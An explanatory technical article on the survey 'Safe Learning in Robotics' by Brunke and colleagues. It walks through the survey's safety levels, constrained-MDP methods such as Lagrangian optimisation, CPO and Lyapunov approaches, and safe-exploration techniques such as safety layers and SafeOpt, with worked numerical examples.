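# Safe reinforcement learning and safe exploration in "Safe Learning in Robotics" by Lukas Brunke and co-authors

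## What the survey covers and how it grades safety

Safe learning in robotics studies how a robot can improve its behaviour from data while staying within limits that its designers set. For example, a delivery drone should learn to fly with an unfamiliar parcel without hitting a wall. Much of this work is called safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe RL adds limits on what may happen in the process. Safe exploration concerns the trials themselves, since a robot has to try unfamiliar actions to learn, and some of those actions may wreck it.

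Control theory, the older engineering discipline of steering machines by feedback, approaches the same problem by starting with a dynamics model (a description of how the robot's state changes after an action). A control engineer then proves that a certain controller, the rule that turns the robot's state into its next action, behaves well as long as the real robot stays within stated bounds of the model. RL, which calls this rule a "policy", usually starts with no model and relies on data.

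### The survey and its authors

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) aims to describe research in control and reinforcement learning (RL) in one vocabulary, for researchers who know one field and want to understand the other. It was posted in August 2021 and appeared in the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems* in 2022. Earlier reviews had mostly covered a single technique or field. By the survey's count, safe RL had grown from tens of publications to over a thousand in the few years since its last major review, which covered work up to 2015.

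Classical robust control gives guarantees, but it must handle every disturbance in a set the engineer chooses beforehand. If a cautious engineer makes that set large, the robot usually performs poorly because it always plans for the worst case. Reinforcement learning adapts much more readily to new situations, but mostly without any proof of what the resulting policy will do. Brunke and colleagues think combining the two is the promising route, and they state that guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. Therefore, without assumptions about the robot, a method can't guarantee anything about its behavior, however well it does in trials.

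The survey presents the shared judgements of seven authors. Lukas Brunke, Melissa Greeff, Adam Hall, Zhaocong Yuan and Siqi Zhou contributed equally, and Jacopo Panerati and Angela Schoellig are the other two. Brunke is a doctoral student of Schoellig's at the University of Toronto and also does research in her group at the Technical University of Munich and at the Vector Institute, according to the Learning Systems and Robotics Lab's *People* page. He co-organised a workshop at the robotics conference ICRA in June 2026 under both university affiliations. His recent work is mostly on safety filters, which check a proposed action against a model and change it as little as possible to keep the robot safe. *SQ-CBF* (Zhao, Brunke and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a filter that keeps a robot arm from colliding with things in a cluttered scene.

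### One problem statement for both fields

RL usually treats a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the robot is in some state (for a drone, its position, velocity and tilt), takes an action, and receives a reward. Its next state comes from a probability distribution that depends only on the current state and action. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward. If all the transition probabilities and rewards were known, the best policy could be computed directly. In most robot problems they aren't, so the learner has to gather data by acting, more or less at random at first.

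A reinforcement learner faces an exploration-exploitation dilemma. It can take the action that looks best on the data so far, or try a worse-looking one to learn more. A bad exploratory action wastes a little computing time in a simulator, but on hardware it can destroy the robot. A plain Markov decision process (MDP) doesn't mark any state as off limits. A designer can subtract reward for a crash, but enough reward elsewhere will outweigh the penalty.

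To make the fields comparable, Brunke and colleagues write every task with the same three ingredients. One is the dynamics,

$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at time step $k$, $u_k$ the action and $w_k$ random noise. Another is the task cost $J$, which adds up a cost for each step of a run of $N$ steps and a final cost for the state in which the run ends. (RL's reward is the same thing with the sign reversed, usually with later rewards counting for less.) The last ingredient is a set of constraint functions $c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, one for each safety requirement $j$. By convention the robot satisfies a requirement when its $c$ is zero or less. A constraint can concern the state, such as staying in a lane, or the action, such as the most thrust a motor can deliver. The survey also counts stability as a safety requirement, for instance that the robot's motion converges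 to the desired path.

Any of the three may be partly unknown at the start, and so the survey splits each into a part known beforehand and a part to learn. For the dynamics the split is

$$f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k) = \bar f_k(x_k, u_k) + \hat f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k).$$

For the drone with the parcel, $\bar f$ is the behaviour of the drone as built, which its maker can derive from physics and the parts list, and $\hat f$ is the effect of the parcel's unknown weight on the flight. A safe learning method uses the prior knowledge and the data to find a policy that keeps $J$ low while respecting the constraints. In this notation, the old division between control theory and RL is mostly about how much of the dynamics each term covers. Control theory typically starts with a substantial $\bar f$ and a bound on $\hat f$, while RL in its usual form has no $\bar f$ and no bound on $\hat f$.

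### Three levels of safety

"Respecting the constraints" can mean several things, and Brunke and colleagues grade methods by which of them a method delivers. Safety Level III is the strongest. Every constraint holds at every time step:

$$c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } k \text{ and } j.$$

Safety Level II asks that each constraint hold with at least a stated probability $p^j$ at each time step:

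$$\Pr\big(c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0\big) \ge p^j \quad \text{for all } k \text{ and } j.$$

Safety Level I only encourages the robot to satisfy the constraints, and it comes in two forms. In one, the designer loosens the constraint to $c_k^j \le \epsilon_j$, where the slack $\epsilon_j \ge 0$ is an amount by which the robot may overstep, and adds to the task cost a penalty that vanishes only when all the slack is zero. The robot may then break the constraint whenever doing so saves more than the penalty. The other form limits an expected total over the whole run:

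$$J_{c^j} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k)\right] \le d_j.$$

An MDP with limits of this second kind, usually with later costs counting for less, is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and much of safe RL starts from it. A single robot can also have constraints at different safety levels. For example, a motor's maximum thrust is normally a hard constraint, while the edge of the preferred flight corridor may be a soft one.

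A small example shows how much the levels differ. Suppose that each run lasts 100 steps, that each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and each safe step a cost of 0, and that the limit on the expected total cost is $d = 1$. Policy A is unsafe for exactly one step, always the same one, in every run. Policy B is safe throughout 49 of every 50 runs and unsafe for 50 steps in the remaining one. Both policies have an expected cost of 1 (for B, $50/50$), so both meet the limit, and a method that uses only expected cost cannot distinguish them.

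Level II does separate them. At any given step, B is unsafe in at most one run out of 50, so it meets Level II with $p = 0.98$. A is unsafe at one particular step in every run, so its probability of being safe at that step is zero, and it fails Level II for every $p$ above zero. Neither policy meets Level III, since each is sometimes unsafe.

It would be a mistake to conclude that B is the safer robot. If A's one bad step is a wheel touching the lane marking, and B spends its 50 in the oncoming lane, most people would rather ride with A. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, none of these tests registers how bad a violation is. (A cost that grows with the size of the violation would, though then the designer has to be careful with signs. The formula for $J_c$ adds up $c$ itself, and if $c$ goes negative at safe steps, a comfortable margin at one moment can pay for a collision at another.)

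A higher level also does not automatically include a lower one. A policy that is unsafe at each of the 100 steps with probability 0.02, independently of the other steps, meets Level II with $p = 0.98$, just as B does. But its expected cost is 2, which breaks the limit $d = 1$ that A and B both satisfy, and only about 13% of its runs are free of violations. The Level II probability applies to one step at a time, so small chances of violation add up over a long run. A cost limit can also guarantee Level II if it is tight enough. The chance of a violation at any one step cannot exceed the expected number of violations in the run, so $d = 0.02$ would guarantee $p = 0.98$. Because the level only identifies the kind of guarantee a method makes, a buyer also needs to know the numbers.

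### Three families of methods

Brunke and colleagues sort the methods themselves into three families, largely by what the designer knows before learning starts.

Methods that learn uncertain dynamics start with a model of the robot and use data to learn the unknown part $\hat f$. They often use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The safety argument comes from control theory. The controller accounts for all the behavior that the remaining uncertainty permits, so it can be less conservative as data reduces that uncertainty. These methods typically reach Level II or III.

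Methods that certify learned controllers also reach Level II or III, but without changing how the controller learns. They restrict a policy that may not account for safety, or correct its output, for instance with a safety filter. They also need a model known in advance and some description of how wrong it can be.

The methods that encourage safety in RL come between the two in the survey's order and are graded Level I. They usually have no prior model, and for some the constraints are also unknown beforehand.

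Safe RL gets a low grade in the survey partly because of this sorting. In 2017, Felix Berkenkamp and co-authors published a model-based RL method that keeps a probabilistic guarantee of stability while it learns, which is Level II. The survey files it under learning uncertain dynamics because it needs a nominal model, a known limit on how sharply the dynamics can vary, and a safe policy to start from. The claim that safe RL reaches only Level I is therefore closer to the claim that RL without a prior model reaches only Level I. This narrower claim is less surprising and better supported, since guarantees depend on prior knowledge of the system.

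Within the RL family, the survey covers safe exploration, RL on constrained MDPs, risk-averse RL, and robust RL. Safe exploration restricts what the learner may try, for example by replacing a risky action with a nearby safer one or by training a second network to predict failure. RL on constrained MDPs keeps expected total cost under a limit, often by adding an adjustable penalty for violations.

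Risk-averse RL estimates how bad outcomes could be and tries to avoid the bad ones. One approach trains a group of neural networks to predict the probability of a collision from the robot's state and planned actions, and a planner then avoids plans that look dangerous. Another trains a model on many variants of a robot without any caution, and switches to cautious actions only when adapting to the target robot. A common measure of risk is conditional value at risk, the average cost over some worst fraction of outcomes. Over the worst 2% of runs, it is 1 for policy A above and 50 for policy B. A is therefore safer by this measure, while B is safer by the Level II criterion. Both criteria are sensible, and a designer has to choose between a small violation that is certain and a long one that is rare. The survey places risk-averse methods at Level I because their estimates come from learned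 models with no proven bound on the error.

Robust RL prepares a policy for dynamics other than those it trained on. In its strict form it looks for the policy whose cost is lowest in the worst case:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\hat f \in \mathbb{D}} J,$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ is the set of possible values for the unknown part of the dynamics. Adversarial training approximates this with two learners, one that controls the robot and one that tries to destabilise it, each improving in turn while the other stays fixed. Domain randomization is simpler: it trains on many simulated robots or scenes with randomly altered properties such as mass or friction. In one case a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) learned to fly by camera entirely in randomised simulations, and the policy then avoided collisions better in the real world. But an adversary finds only the disturbances it has learned to produce, and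 random sampling can miss the worst case altogether. The formula also contains no $c$. Robust RL protects performance on the task, and it protects safety only as far as the designer has put safety into the cost.

### What the grades leave out

A grade on this scale measures how reliably a robot satisfies constraints that someone has already chosen. Some methods in the survey learn a constraint function from data, but they still need a signal that indicates when a violation occurs or how close one is. The grade doesn't measure whether the constraints are the right ones, and Brunke and colleagues leave open how to define safety around people. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues partly addressed that question in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), which combined 3D perception with large language models so that a robot arm would respect "common-sense" constraints, such as not carrying a cup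 of water over a laptop. A constraint against collisions wouldn't rule this out, because the arm can do it without touching anything.

The survey also leaves out perception, planning, multi-robot systems and state estimation, which means working out from sensor readings where the robot is and how it is moving. Its problem statement assumes that the state can be measured directly, though possibly with noise. A real drone may have to estimate its position from camera images alone. If it misjudges its distance from a wall by half a metre, a proof that its estimated position stays clear of the wall does not guarantee that the drone itself will.

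## Learning under a limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) places a limit $d$ on the expected total safety cost $J_c$. This limit can express almost any notion of safety, since a designer only has to assign a cost to whatever the robot should do less of. If a CMDP has few states and actions and all its transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds the best policy directly.

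Robots don't fit that description. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated humanoid whose state consists of 102 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about $5 \times 10^{30}$ states. Deep RL handles this many states by using a neural network as the policy, but Brunke and colleagues name two difficulties in adding the constraint.

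Learning under a limit on expected cost raises two problems. The designer has to build the limit into an algorithm that otherwise only lowers the task cost, and has to estimate $J_c$ for a new policy before the robot uses it, when all the data come from earlier policies. In principle, one can reweight each recorded run by how much likelier the new policy makes it, but in practice the weights become extremely large. If a run lasts 100 steps and the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to take each of the recorded actions, the weight of that run is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, and a few such runs outweigh the rest of the data.

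### Putting a price on violations

Lagrangian methods deal with enforcement by turning the limit into a price. They combine the task cost $J$ and the safety cost into

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

and look for the policy $\pi$ that minimises $L$ and the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ that maximises it. The multiplier is the price of one unit of safety cost. Training alternates between two updates. An ordinary RL algorithm improves the policy at the current price, and then the price changes according to

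$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose a robot can drive fast or slowly. Fast driving has $J = 0$ and $J_c = 10$, slow driving has $J = 4$ and $J_c = 0$, and the limit is $d = 2$. The best policy drives fast in 20% of runs, which meets the limit exactly and gives an average task cost of 3.2. With a multiplier of $\lambda$, $L$ is $8\lambda$ for fast driving and $4 - 2\lambda$ for slow driving. The two are equal at $\lambda = 0.4$. Fast driving has the lower $L$ below that value, and slow driving has the lower $L$ above it.

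If $\lambda$ starts at 0, with $\eta = 0.03$, and the learner finds the best policy for each value of $\lambda$, a fast policy raises $\lambda$ by 0.24 and a slow one lowers it by 0.06. So $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 0.24, 0.48, 0.42 and 0.36, and then repeats a loop. The learner chooses the fast policy at 0.36 and the slow one at 0.60, 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42, which returns $\lambda$ to 0.36.

Over each loop the average safety cost is 2 and the average task cost is 3.2, just as for the best mixture. But none of the five policies is that mixture. Every fast policy has a safety cost of 10, five times the limit, and a designer who stops training at the wrong moment is left with one. A smaller step size keeps $\lambda$ closer to 0.4 without changing the pattern of one fast policy to four slow ones, and a high starting price only postpones the first fast policy. (Real learners change their policies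 gradually and can settle on something in between, so the swings are usually less stark than this.)

Achiam and colleagues saw something similar in simulation when they ran a method of this kind as a baseline. A four-legged robot, the "ant", kept roughly to its limit until about the 350th iteration, when it learned to run. Its safety cost then rose faster than the multiplier. In tests with a simpler robot, starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the policy within the limit but sometimes greatly reduced its reward. It is also hard to choose a fixed penalty that works well. For the ant, a penalty of 1 led to policies with huge safety costs, and a penalty of 5 led to policies that never earned any reward.

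A Lagrangian method requires only a way to measure the safety cost, not a safe initial policy. The learned policy meets the limit once training has converged, but policies used during training may exceed it.

In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) instead put the limit on the average cost of the worst runs (conditional value at risk). If every fast run of the driving robot costs exactly 10, the mixture with 20% fast driving has an average cost of 10 over its worst fifth of runs. To bring that average down to 2, the robot may drive fast in only 4% of runs. The algorithms must also learn the cost at which the worst fraction begins, in addition to the policy and the multiplier. Chow and colleagues proved that the algorithms converge to locally optimal policies, which no small change would improve, but this guarantee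 again covers only the end of training. They tested the algorithms on choosing when to stop and on recommending advertisements, not on robots.

### Limiting how far one update can go

Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimization (CPO) aims to keep every policy during training close to the limit. To do this, it makes small changes to the policy and predicts how each one will affect the safety cost.

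A trust region keeps the change small. It limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the new policy $\pi_{k+1}$ and the old policy $\pi_k$ to at most $\delta$. Achiam and colleagues used $\delta = 0.01$, which lets an update move at most about 7% of the probability from some actions to others, averaged over the states the old policy visits.

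The prediction comes from a surrogate, a stand-in for $J_c$ that the learner can compute from the old policy's data:

$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\ a \sim \pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes a cost $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. $A_c(s,a)$ is the extra expected safety cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the old policy. The surrogate averages this over the new policy's actions but over the *old* policy's states. This avoids the exploding weights because the learner never has to reweight a whole run, but it ignores how the new policy changes which states the robot visits. That hardly matters when the policy change is tiny, and the trust region is meant to keep the change small.

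Achiam and colleagues proved how much it can matter at worst. After one update,

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest expected change in safety cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. With their settings of $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term comes to about $5{,}630\,\epsilon$.

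For the ant and the humanoid running in a circle, the limit was 10. If $\epsilon = 0.1$, meaning that in the worst state the new policy's choice changes the expected cost by a tenth of one unsafe step, the bound allows a safety cost of 573. But if an unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted total can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 200$, even for a robot that is unsafe at every step, so the bound is true but rules out no policy. Holding the overshoot to 1 with the same $\epsilon$ would require a $\delta$ about 300,000 times smaller, and training would make hardly any progress.

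A stricter version of the update subtracts the worst-case error from the limit in advance, so if the first policy meets the limit, all later ones do too. Achiam and colleagues did not use it because its steps would be too small to be practical. The version they used also replaces the surrogate with a linear approximation and estimates everything from samples, and the bound covers neither source of error. If an update violates the limit and the next one cannot correct this, the algorithm temporarily stops optimizing for the task and only reduces the safety cost.

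Brunke and colleagues write of "near constraint satisfaction" because the proof for CPO permits an overshoot at each update. They grade CPO at Level I because, even without overshoot, it would limit only an expected total, which is how the survey defines that level.

In experiments, CPO did far better than its bound suggests, holding a simulated point-shaped robot almost exactly at its limit and more complicated robots close to theirs. These trials are decent evidence for CPO on those tasks, but the proof adds little to that evidence. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, a 2026 successor that also accounts for the spread of costs, has a bound that, like CPO's, loosens as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The bound also leaves out estimation error.

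### A condition for every state

Another way to avoid estimating whole runs is to replace the limit on the run with a condition that the learner can check in each state. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a Lyapunov function, a tool that control engineers use to prove stability. In a CMDP it works like an allowance. $L(x)$ is the safety cost that the robot may still run up from state $x$ onwards, and a policy qualifies if

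$$c(x) + \mathbb{E}\big[L(x')\big] \le L(x) \ \text{ for every state } x, \qquad L(x_0) \le d,$$

where $c(x)$ is the safety cost of being in $x$, $x'$ is the next state and $x_0$ is the starting state. At each step, the cost just incurred plus the expected allowance afterwards must fit inside the present allowance. Follow the condition from the start of the run to its end, and the expected total cannot exceed $L(x_0)$, which is at most $d$.

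To set the allowance, the method needs a starting policy that already meets the limit. In the simplest construction, $L$ is the expected future cost under that policy plus an equal share of the unused budget for each remaining step. If the limit is 5, the starting policy has an expected cost of 1 and a run is expected to last 200 steps, each step's share is 0.02, which the learner can use to do the task better. The next allowance is then computed from the improved policy. When the learner can compute all these quantities exactly, every policy in the sequence meets the limit and does the task at least as well as the one before. The sequence may still stop short of the best policy. Chow and colleagues' proof that the allowed policies include the best one requires the starting policy to be close enough to it, which is hard to check without knowing the best policy.

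They tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles covering about 30% of the terrain. When the learner didn't know the grid, they started it from a random policy, which isn't safe in general. They report that once it found a safe policy, all later policies were safe, while the Lagrangian methods were more likely to break the limit.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, extended the approach to continuous actions such as wheel speeds. One version adjusts the policy's parameters after each update, and the other uses a safety layer to correct each action. Neural networks now estimate the allowance, so the guarantee holds only if their errors are ignored. In a simulated navigation task that limited the energy of collisions, every algorithm tested, including both of theirs, settled above the limit. Chow and colleagues attributed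 this to approximation error, randomness in the task and a limit that was probably too strict. Their methods still reached the goal within the collision limit more often than the Lagrangian method did.

### Counting the cost so far

An allowance for the future is one way to split up the cost of a run. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, split it at the present moment. An ordinary value function $V_c(x)$ estimates the safety cost still to come from state $x$. Their backward value function $\overleftarrow{V}_c(x)$ estimates the cost that a robot now in $x$ has already run up. The policy must satisfy

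$$\overleftarrow{V}_c(x) + V_c(x) - c(x) \le d$$

in every state. (The subtraction is there because both estimates include the cost of the present state.) The learner can train both estimates on the same recorded steps, and it doesn't have to construct an allowance by solving a separate optimisation problem, so the method is cheaper to run than the general Lyapunov approach.

Like the Lyapunov method, it preserves safety only if it has a safe policy to begin with. The proof also requires slow updates. In any state, the new policy may move at most

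$$\frac{d - J_c(\pi_k)}{2\,c_{\max} T^2}$$

of the probability between actions, where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a step and $T$ the length of a run. One of Satija and colleagues' test problems was a grid with pits, with $d = 20$, $c_{\max} = 10$ and $T = 200$. Even for a policy that never touches a pit, the formula allows a change of 0.0025%. For a policy that has used its whole budget, it allows no change whatever. This is CPO's trouble in another form: a proof that covers the worst case over a long run has room only for steps that nobody would take in practice.

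A subtler weakness lies in $\overleftarrow{V}_c$ itself, which averages over all the ways of reaching a state. A robot that fell into two pits on its way to a square gets the same estimate as one that fell into none, unless the designer adds the running total to the state.

Satija and colleagues started their experiments from random policies, and on two of the tasks the cost exceeded the limit early in training. Afterwards their method mostly stayed within the limit, and did so more consistently than the Lyapunov method, though it lost some reward on the grid task. It did worst on a task where a point-shaped robot circled inside a narrow safe strip. The robot was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm with no safety constraints of its own. Some runs ended in a good policy, but in others the learner got stuck among unsafe states and never recovered. Satija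 and colleagues explain the early violations by noting that "it is impossible to be 100% safe without some knowledge." The robot has to get that knowledge by exploring if the designer doesn't supply it.

### From naive tasks to harder benchmarks

Brunke and colleagues concluded in 2021 that much of this work "remains confined to rather naive simulated tasks". Tasks such as grids with pits and points running in circles support this conclusion. The navigation work of Chow and colleagues is a partial exception. After training in simulation, their policy drove a real Fetch robot for 500 metres through an office with narrow corridors and people walking about. The survey cites this work but doesn't mention the robot. The robot avoided the people and the furniture, and it stopped when it could find no clear path. It also wobbled in a way that it hadn't in simulation, probably because the wheels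 slipped on the floor. However, the test used a finished policy, and the robot did no learning in the office.

By then, harder simulated tasks already existed in Safety Gym, which Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released in 2019. Its robots reach goals, press buttons and push boxes among hazards. Lagrangian methods kept to the limit better than CPO on these tasks, the opposite of what Achiam had found on simpler tasks two years before. The three attributed CPO's failures to its approximation errors. Because the proof for CPO is so loose, the case for it had rested on the earlier trials, and the new result weakened that case considerably. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added tasks with several robots at once and tasks with robots that receive only camera images, though all the tasks were still simulated.

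Later methods have reduced violations, at least in finished policies. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) describes a variant of the method, designed to limit the worst outcomes. It reports zero violations in simulated navigation tasks, which none of the other PPO-based methods in its comparison achieved. But the variant works only once its extra variables have converged. Lagrangian methods also remain sensitive to how one sets the multiplier. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a new way of updating the policy near the limit, compares its method with a Lagrangian version of PPO at four starting values of $\lambda$ and four step sizes.

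*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for fast simulated tests, measures violations during training separately. Its score is the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the limit, so a method that never exceeds the limit scores 0. The driving robot, once in its loop, would score 0.8, because one policy in five overshoots by four times the limit and the slow policies, which stay below it, count as zero overshoot.

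The benchmark trained each method for 500 million steps and averaged the results over ten repetitions. P3O, a penalty method built on PPO, learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but had the worst violations on every task but one. On a task where a humanoid must run under a speed limit, its violation score was above 1, meaning its average overshoot was larger than the limit. Every method except FOCOPS, which like CPO restricts the size of each update, went over the limit on that task during training, but all were within it at the end.

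## Exploring without breaking the constraints

A limit on expected cost applies to a whole policy and doesn't determine which unfamiliar action a robot may try next. To rule out disastrous actions, the robot needs knowledge from outside its own trials. Depending on the method, this might be a rough map, a log of old data or a policy that already works. The method tends to fail where that knowledge is wrong or missing.

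### Keeping a way home

Many exploration algorithms are proven to learn their surroundings efficiently. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that these proofs assume ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. No mistake is permanent in an ergodic environment, so the learner can head for whatever it has visited least. The assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot return to its earlier states after a crash.

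Moldovan and Abbeel made recoverability the definition of safety. A robot leaves its home state $s_0$ and follows an exploration policy until someone recalls it at a random time $T$. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\Pr\big(\text{the robot gets from } s_T \text{ back to } s_0 \text{ by following } \pi_r\big) \ge \delta.$$

The probability covers both chance events and the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings, and the robot must use the same return policy in all the surroundings it considers possible. Suppose the way out of a valley is equally likely to be the left fork or the right, and the wrong fork ends in a ravine. A way home certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of picking it.

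Planning with an average of the possible maps is simpler, but it overestimates the robot's chance of getting through a path that may be blocked. Suppose a path is equally likely to be open or blocked. On the average map, each attempt to use it succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is sure to get through, whereas every attempt fails if the path is really blocked.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that even deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Their practical method uses the average map but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain move. This gives a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, but it makes the method somewhat more cautious than necessary. In one of their grid worlds, the way back had a 20% chance of being blocked, and the method treated the risk as 40%.

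They tested it in two simulations. One was a set of small grids where the robot could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. The other was a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre patch of Mars, with heights from satellite data. The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater. With $\delta = 0.98$, the rover covered more ground and learned more than twice as much about the terrain, measured by the fall in entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty). With $\delta = 0.70$, it learned about eleven times as much as the unrestricted rover. Caution helped here only because the terrain was full of traps.

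The designer has to supply a probability distribution over possible surroundings. The distribution must also let the robot learn about places before it visits them, as the rover did by measuring heights from a distance. If the distribution is badly wrong, the 0.98 figure will be wrong too. Recoverability also doesn't ensure that the robot stays within its constraints, since a robot that scrapes along a wall and then drives home still meets the definition.

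### Correcting one action at a time

A safety layer deals with the constraint directly. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, placed it between the policy and the motors, where it replaces a dangerous action with the nearest one it predicts to be safe. It solves

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{learn}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c(x) + g(x)^\top u \le C,$$

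where $u_{\text{learn}}$ is the action the policy proposes, $\bar c(x)$ is a measured quantity such as position or temperature, and $C$ is its limit. A small neural network supplies $g(x)$, which says how much each part of the action will change that quantity in one time step. Because the prediction is linear in $u$, the answer is a short formula as long as only one constraint matters at a time:

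$$u_{\text{safe}} = u_{\text{learn}} - \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{g^\top u_{\text{learn}} + \bar c - C}{g^\top g}\right) g.$$

A cart at 0.8 m has a limit of 1.0 m, and action $u$ moves it by $0.1u$, so $g = 0.1$. If the policy proposes $u = 3$, the cart would end up at 1.1 m, 0.1 m past the limit. The layer divides this overshoot by $g^2 = 0.01$ to get 10, then multiplies by $g$ to get a correction of 1. It therefore sends $u = 2$, and the cart stops at its limit.

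The cart stops there only if $g$ is right. If the action really moves the cart by $0.12u$, it ends up at 1.04 m. Momentum is a worse problem, because the layer checks only one step ahead. If a cart at 0.98 m is moving 0.05 m per step and its brakes can reduce that by only 0.01 m, the layer can't keep it from passing the limit. Dalal and colleagues dealt with both problems by setting the limit inside the real boundary, so that corrections began early. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, which extends the method to several robots, uses soft constraints, which allow some violation so that the calculation still has a solution when no action satisfies the original constraints.

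In Dalal and colleagues' simulations, a ball had to follow a target inside a box, and a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. With the layer, the learner violated no constraints on any of the four tasks in any of ten repetitions. Penalties for going near the walls did not prevent violations at any of the six margins the researchers tried. The layer also made learning faster. Each violation ended the episode, so a spaceship without the layer kept crashing before it could find the target and never learned the task.

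However, the zero excludes crashes that occurred while Dalal and colleagues collected data to train $g$. They ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode whenever the robot broke a constraint. They argue that a real plant would have a cautious backup controller to take over at that point, or logs from years of operation. That is reasonable for a data centre's cooling system, but less so for a new robot. It is also hard to tell from the model's accuracy whether the logs are good enough. When Dalal and colleagues held one random action fixed through each episode, the network predicted better on its own data, but the resulting layer protected the robot less well.

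Brunke and colleagues tested the safety layer on a simulated cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole while staying within a stretch of track. They compared plain PPO, PPO with a penalty near the limit, and PPO with a safety layer, running each ten times and using over nine hours of simulated data per approach. The penalty and the safety layer reached the same performance, with far fewer violations than plain PPO. The safety layer had the fewest, but it needed careful tuning, especially of the margin at which it starts to act. Its advantage over the penalty was smaller than in the original experiments, where penalties were useless on the spaceship tasks. The two studies used different tasks and learning algorithms, so the benefit of a safety layer over a simple penalty probably depends a good deal on the problem.

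### Growing a region known to be safe

A more cautious approach starts from settings known to be safe and moves outwards only as the evidence allows. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, with an algorithm called SafeOpt. The algorithm suits problems such as tuning a controller, where each trial tests one choice of settings and returns a noisy score. It must keep the score of every setting it tries above a safety threshold, without knowing the score function in advance.

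A Gaussian process fitted to the trials so far gives a lower and an upper bound on the score of each controller setting. A limit $L$ on how fast the score can change extends these bounds to nearby settings. Suppose a setting is safe if its score is at least 0, $L$ is 2, and a controller gain of 1.0 scores at least 0.6. The score cannot fall below 0 within $0.6/2 = 0.3$ of that gain, so all gains from 0.7 to 1.3 are safe. If another trial at 1.0 raises the lower bound to 0.9, the safe range widens to 0.55 through 1.45.

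SafeOpt chooses its next trial from two subsets of the safe settings. One contains the expanders, settings where a good enough result would prove new settings safe. The other contains the settings that might still be the best. SafeOpt tries the setting with the most uncertain score across both subsets. Without the expanders, it could settle on the best gain in its initial range and miss a much better one just outside.

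A robot that explores terrain can't jump from one point to another as a tuning algorithm can. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore added Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the robot be able to return. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the robot visit a state only if the bounds show it is safe, the robot can reach it through safe states, and a safe path leads back from it. Among the expanders that qualify, SafeMDP sends the robot to the most uncertain one by the shortest safe route. They tested it in simulation with a rover on digital terrain maps.

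SafeMDP and SafeOpt don't fit the survey's grading. Brunke and colleagues place the whole RL family at Level I, but they describe safe optimisation as sampling only inputs that respect a threshold, and they cite the constraints of Levels II and III for this. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores all the terrain it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy, without breaking the constraint or getting stuck. SafeOpt also has a high-probability guarantee. If the chance of any violation in the whole run is at most 2%, the chance at each step is also at most 2%, which satisfies Level II with $p = 0.98$. This is stronger than Level II requires, because it also limits the total risk over the run.

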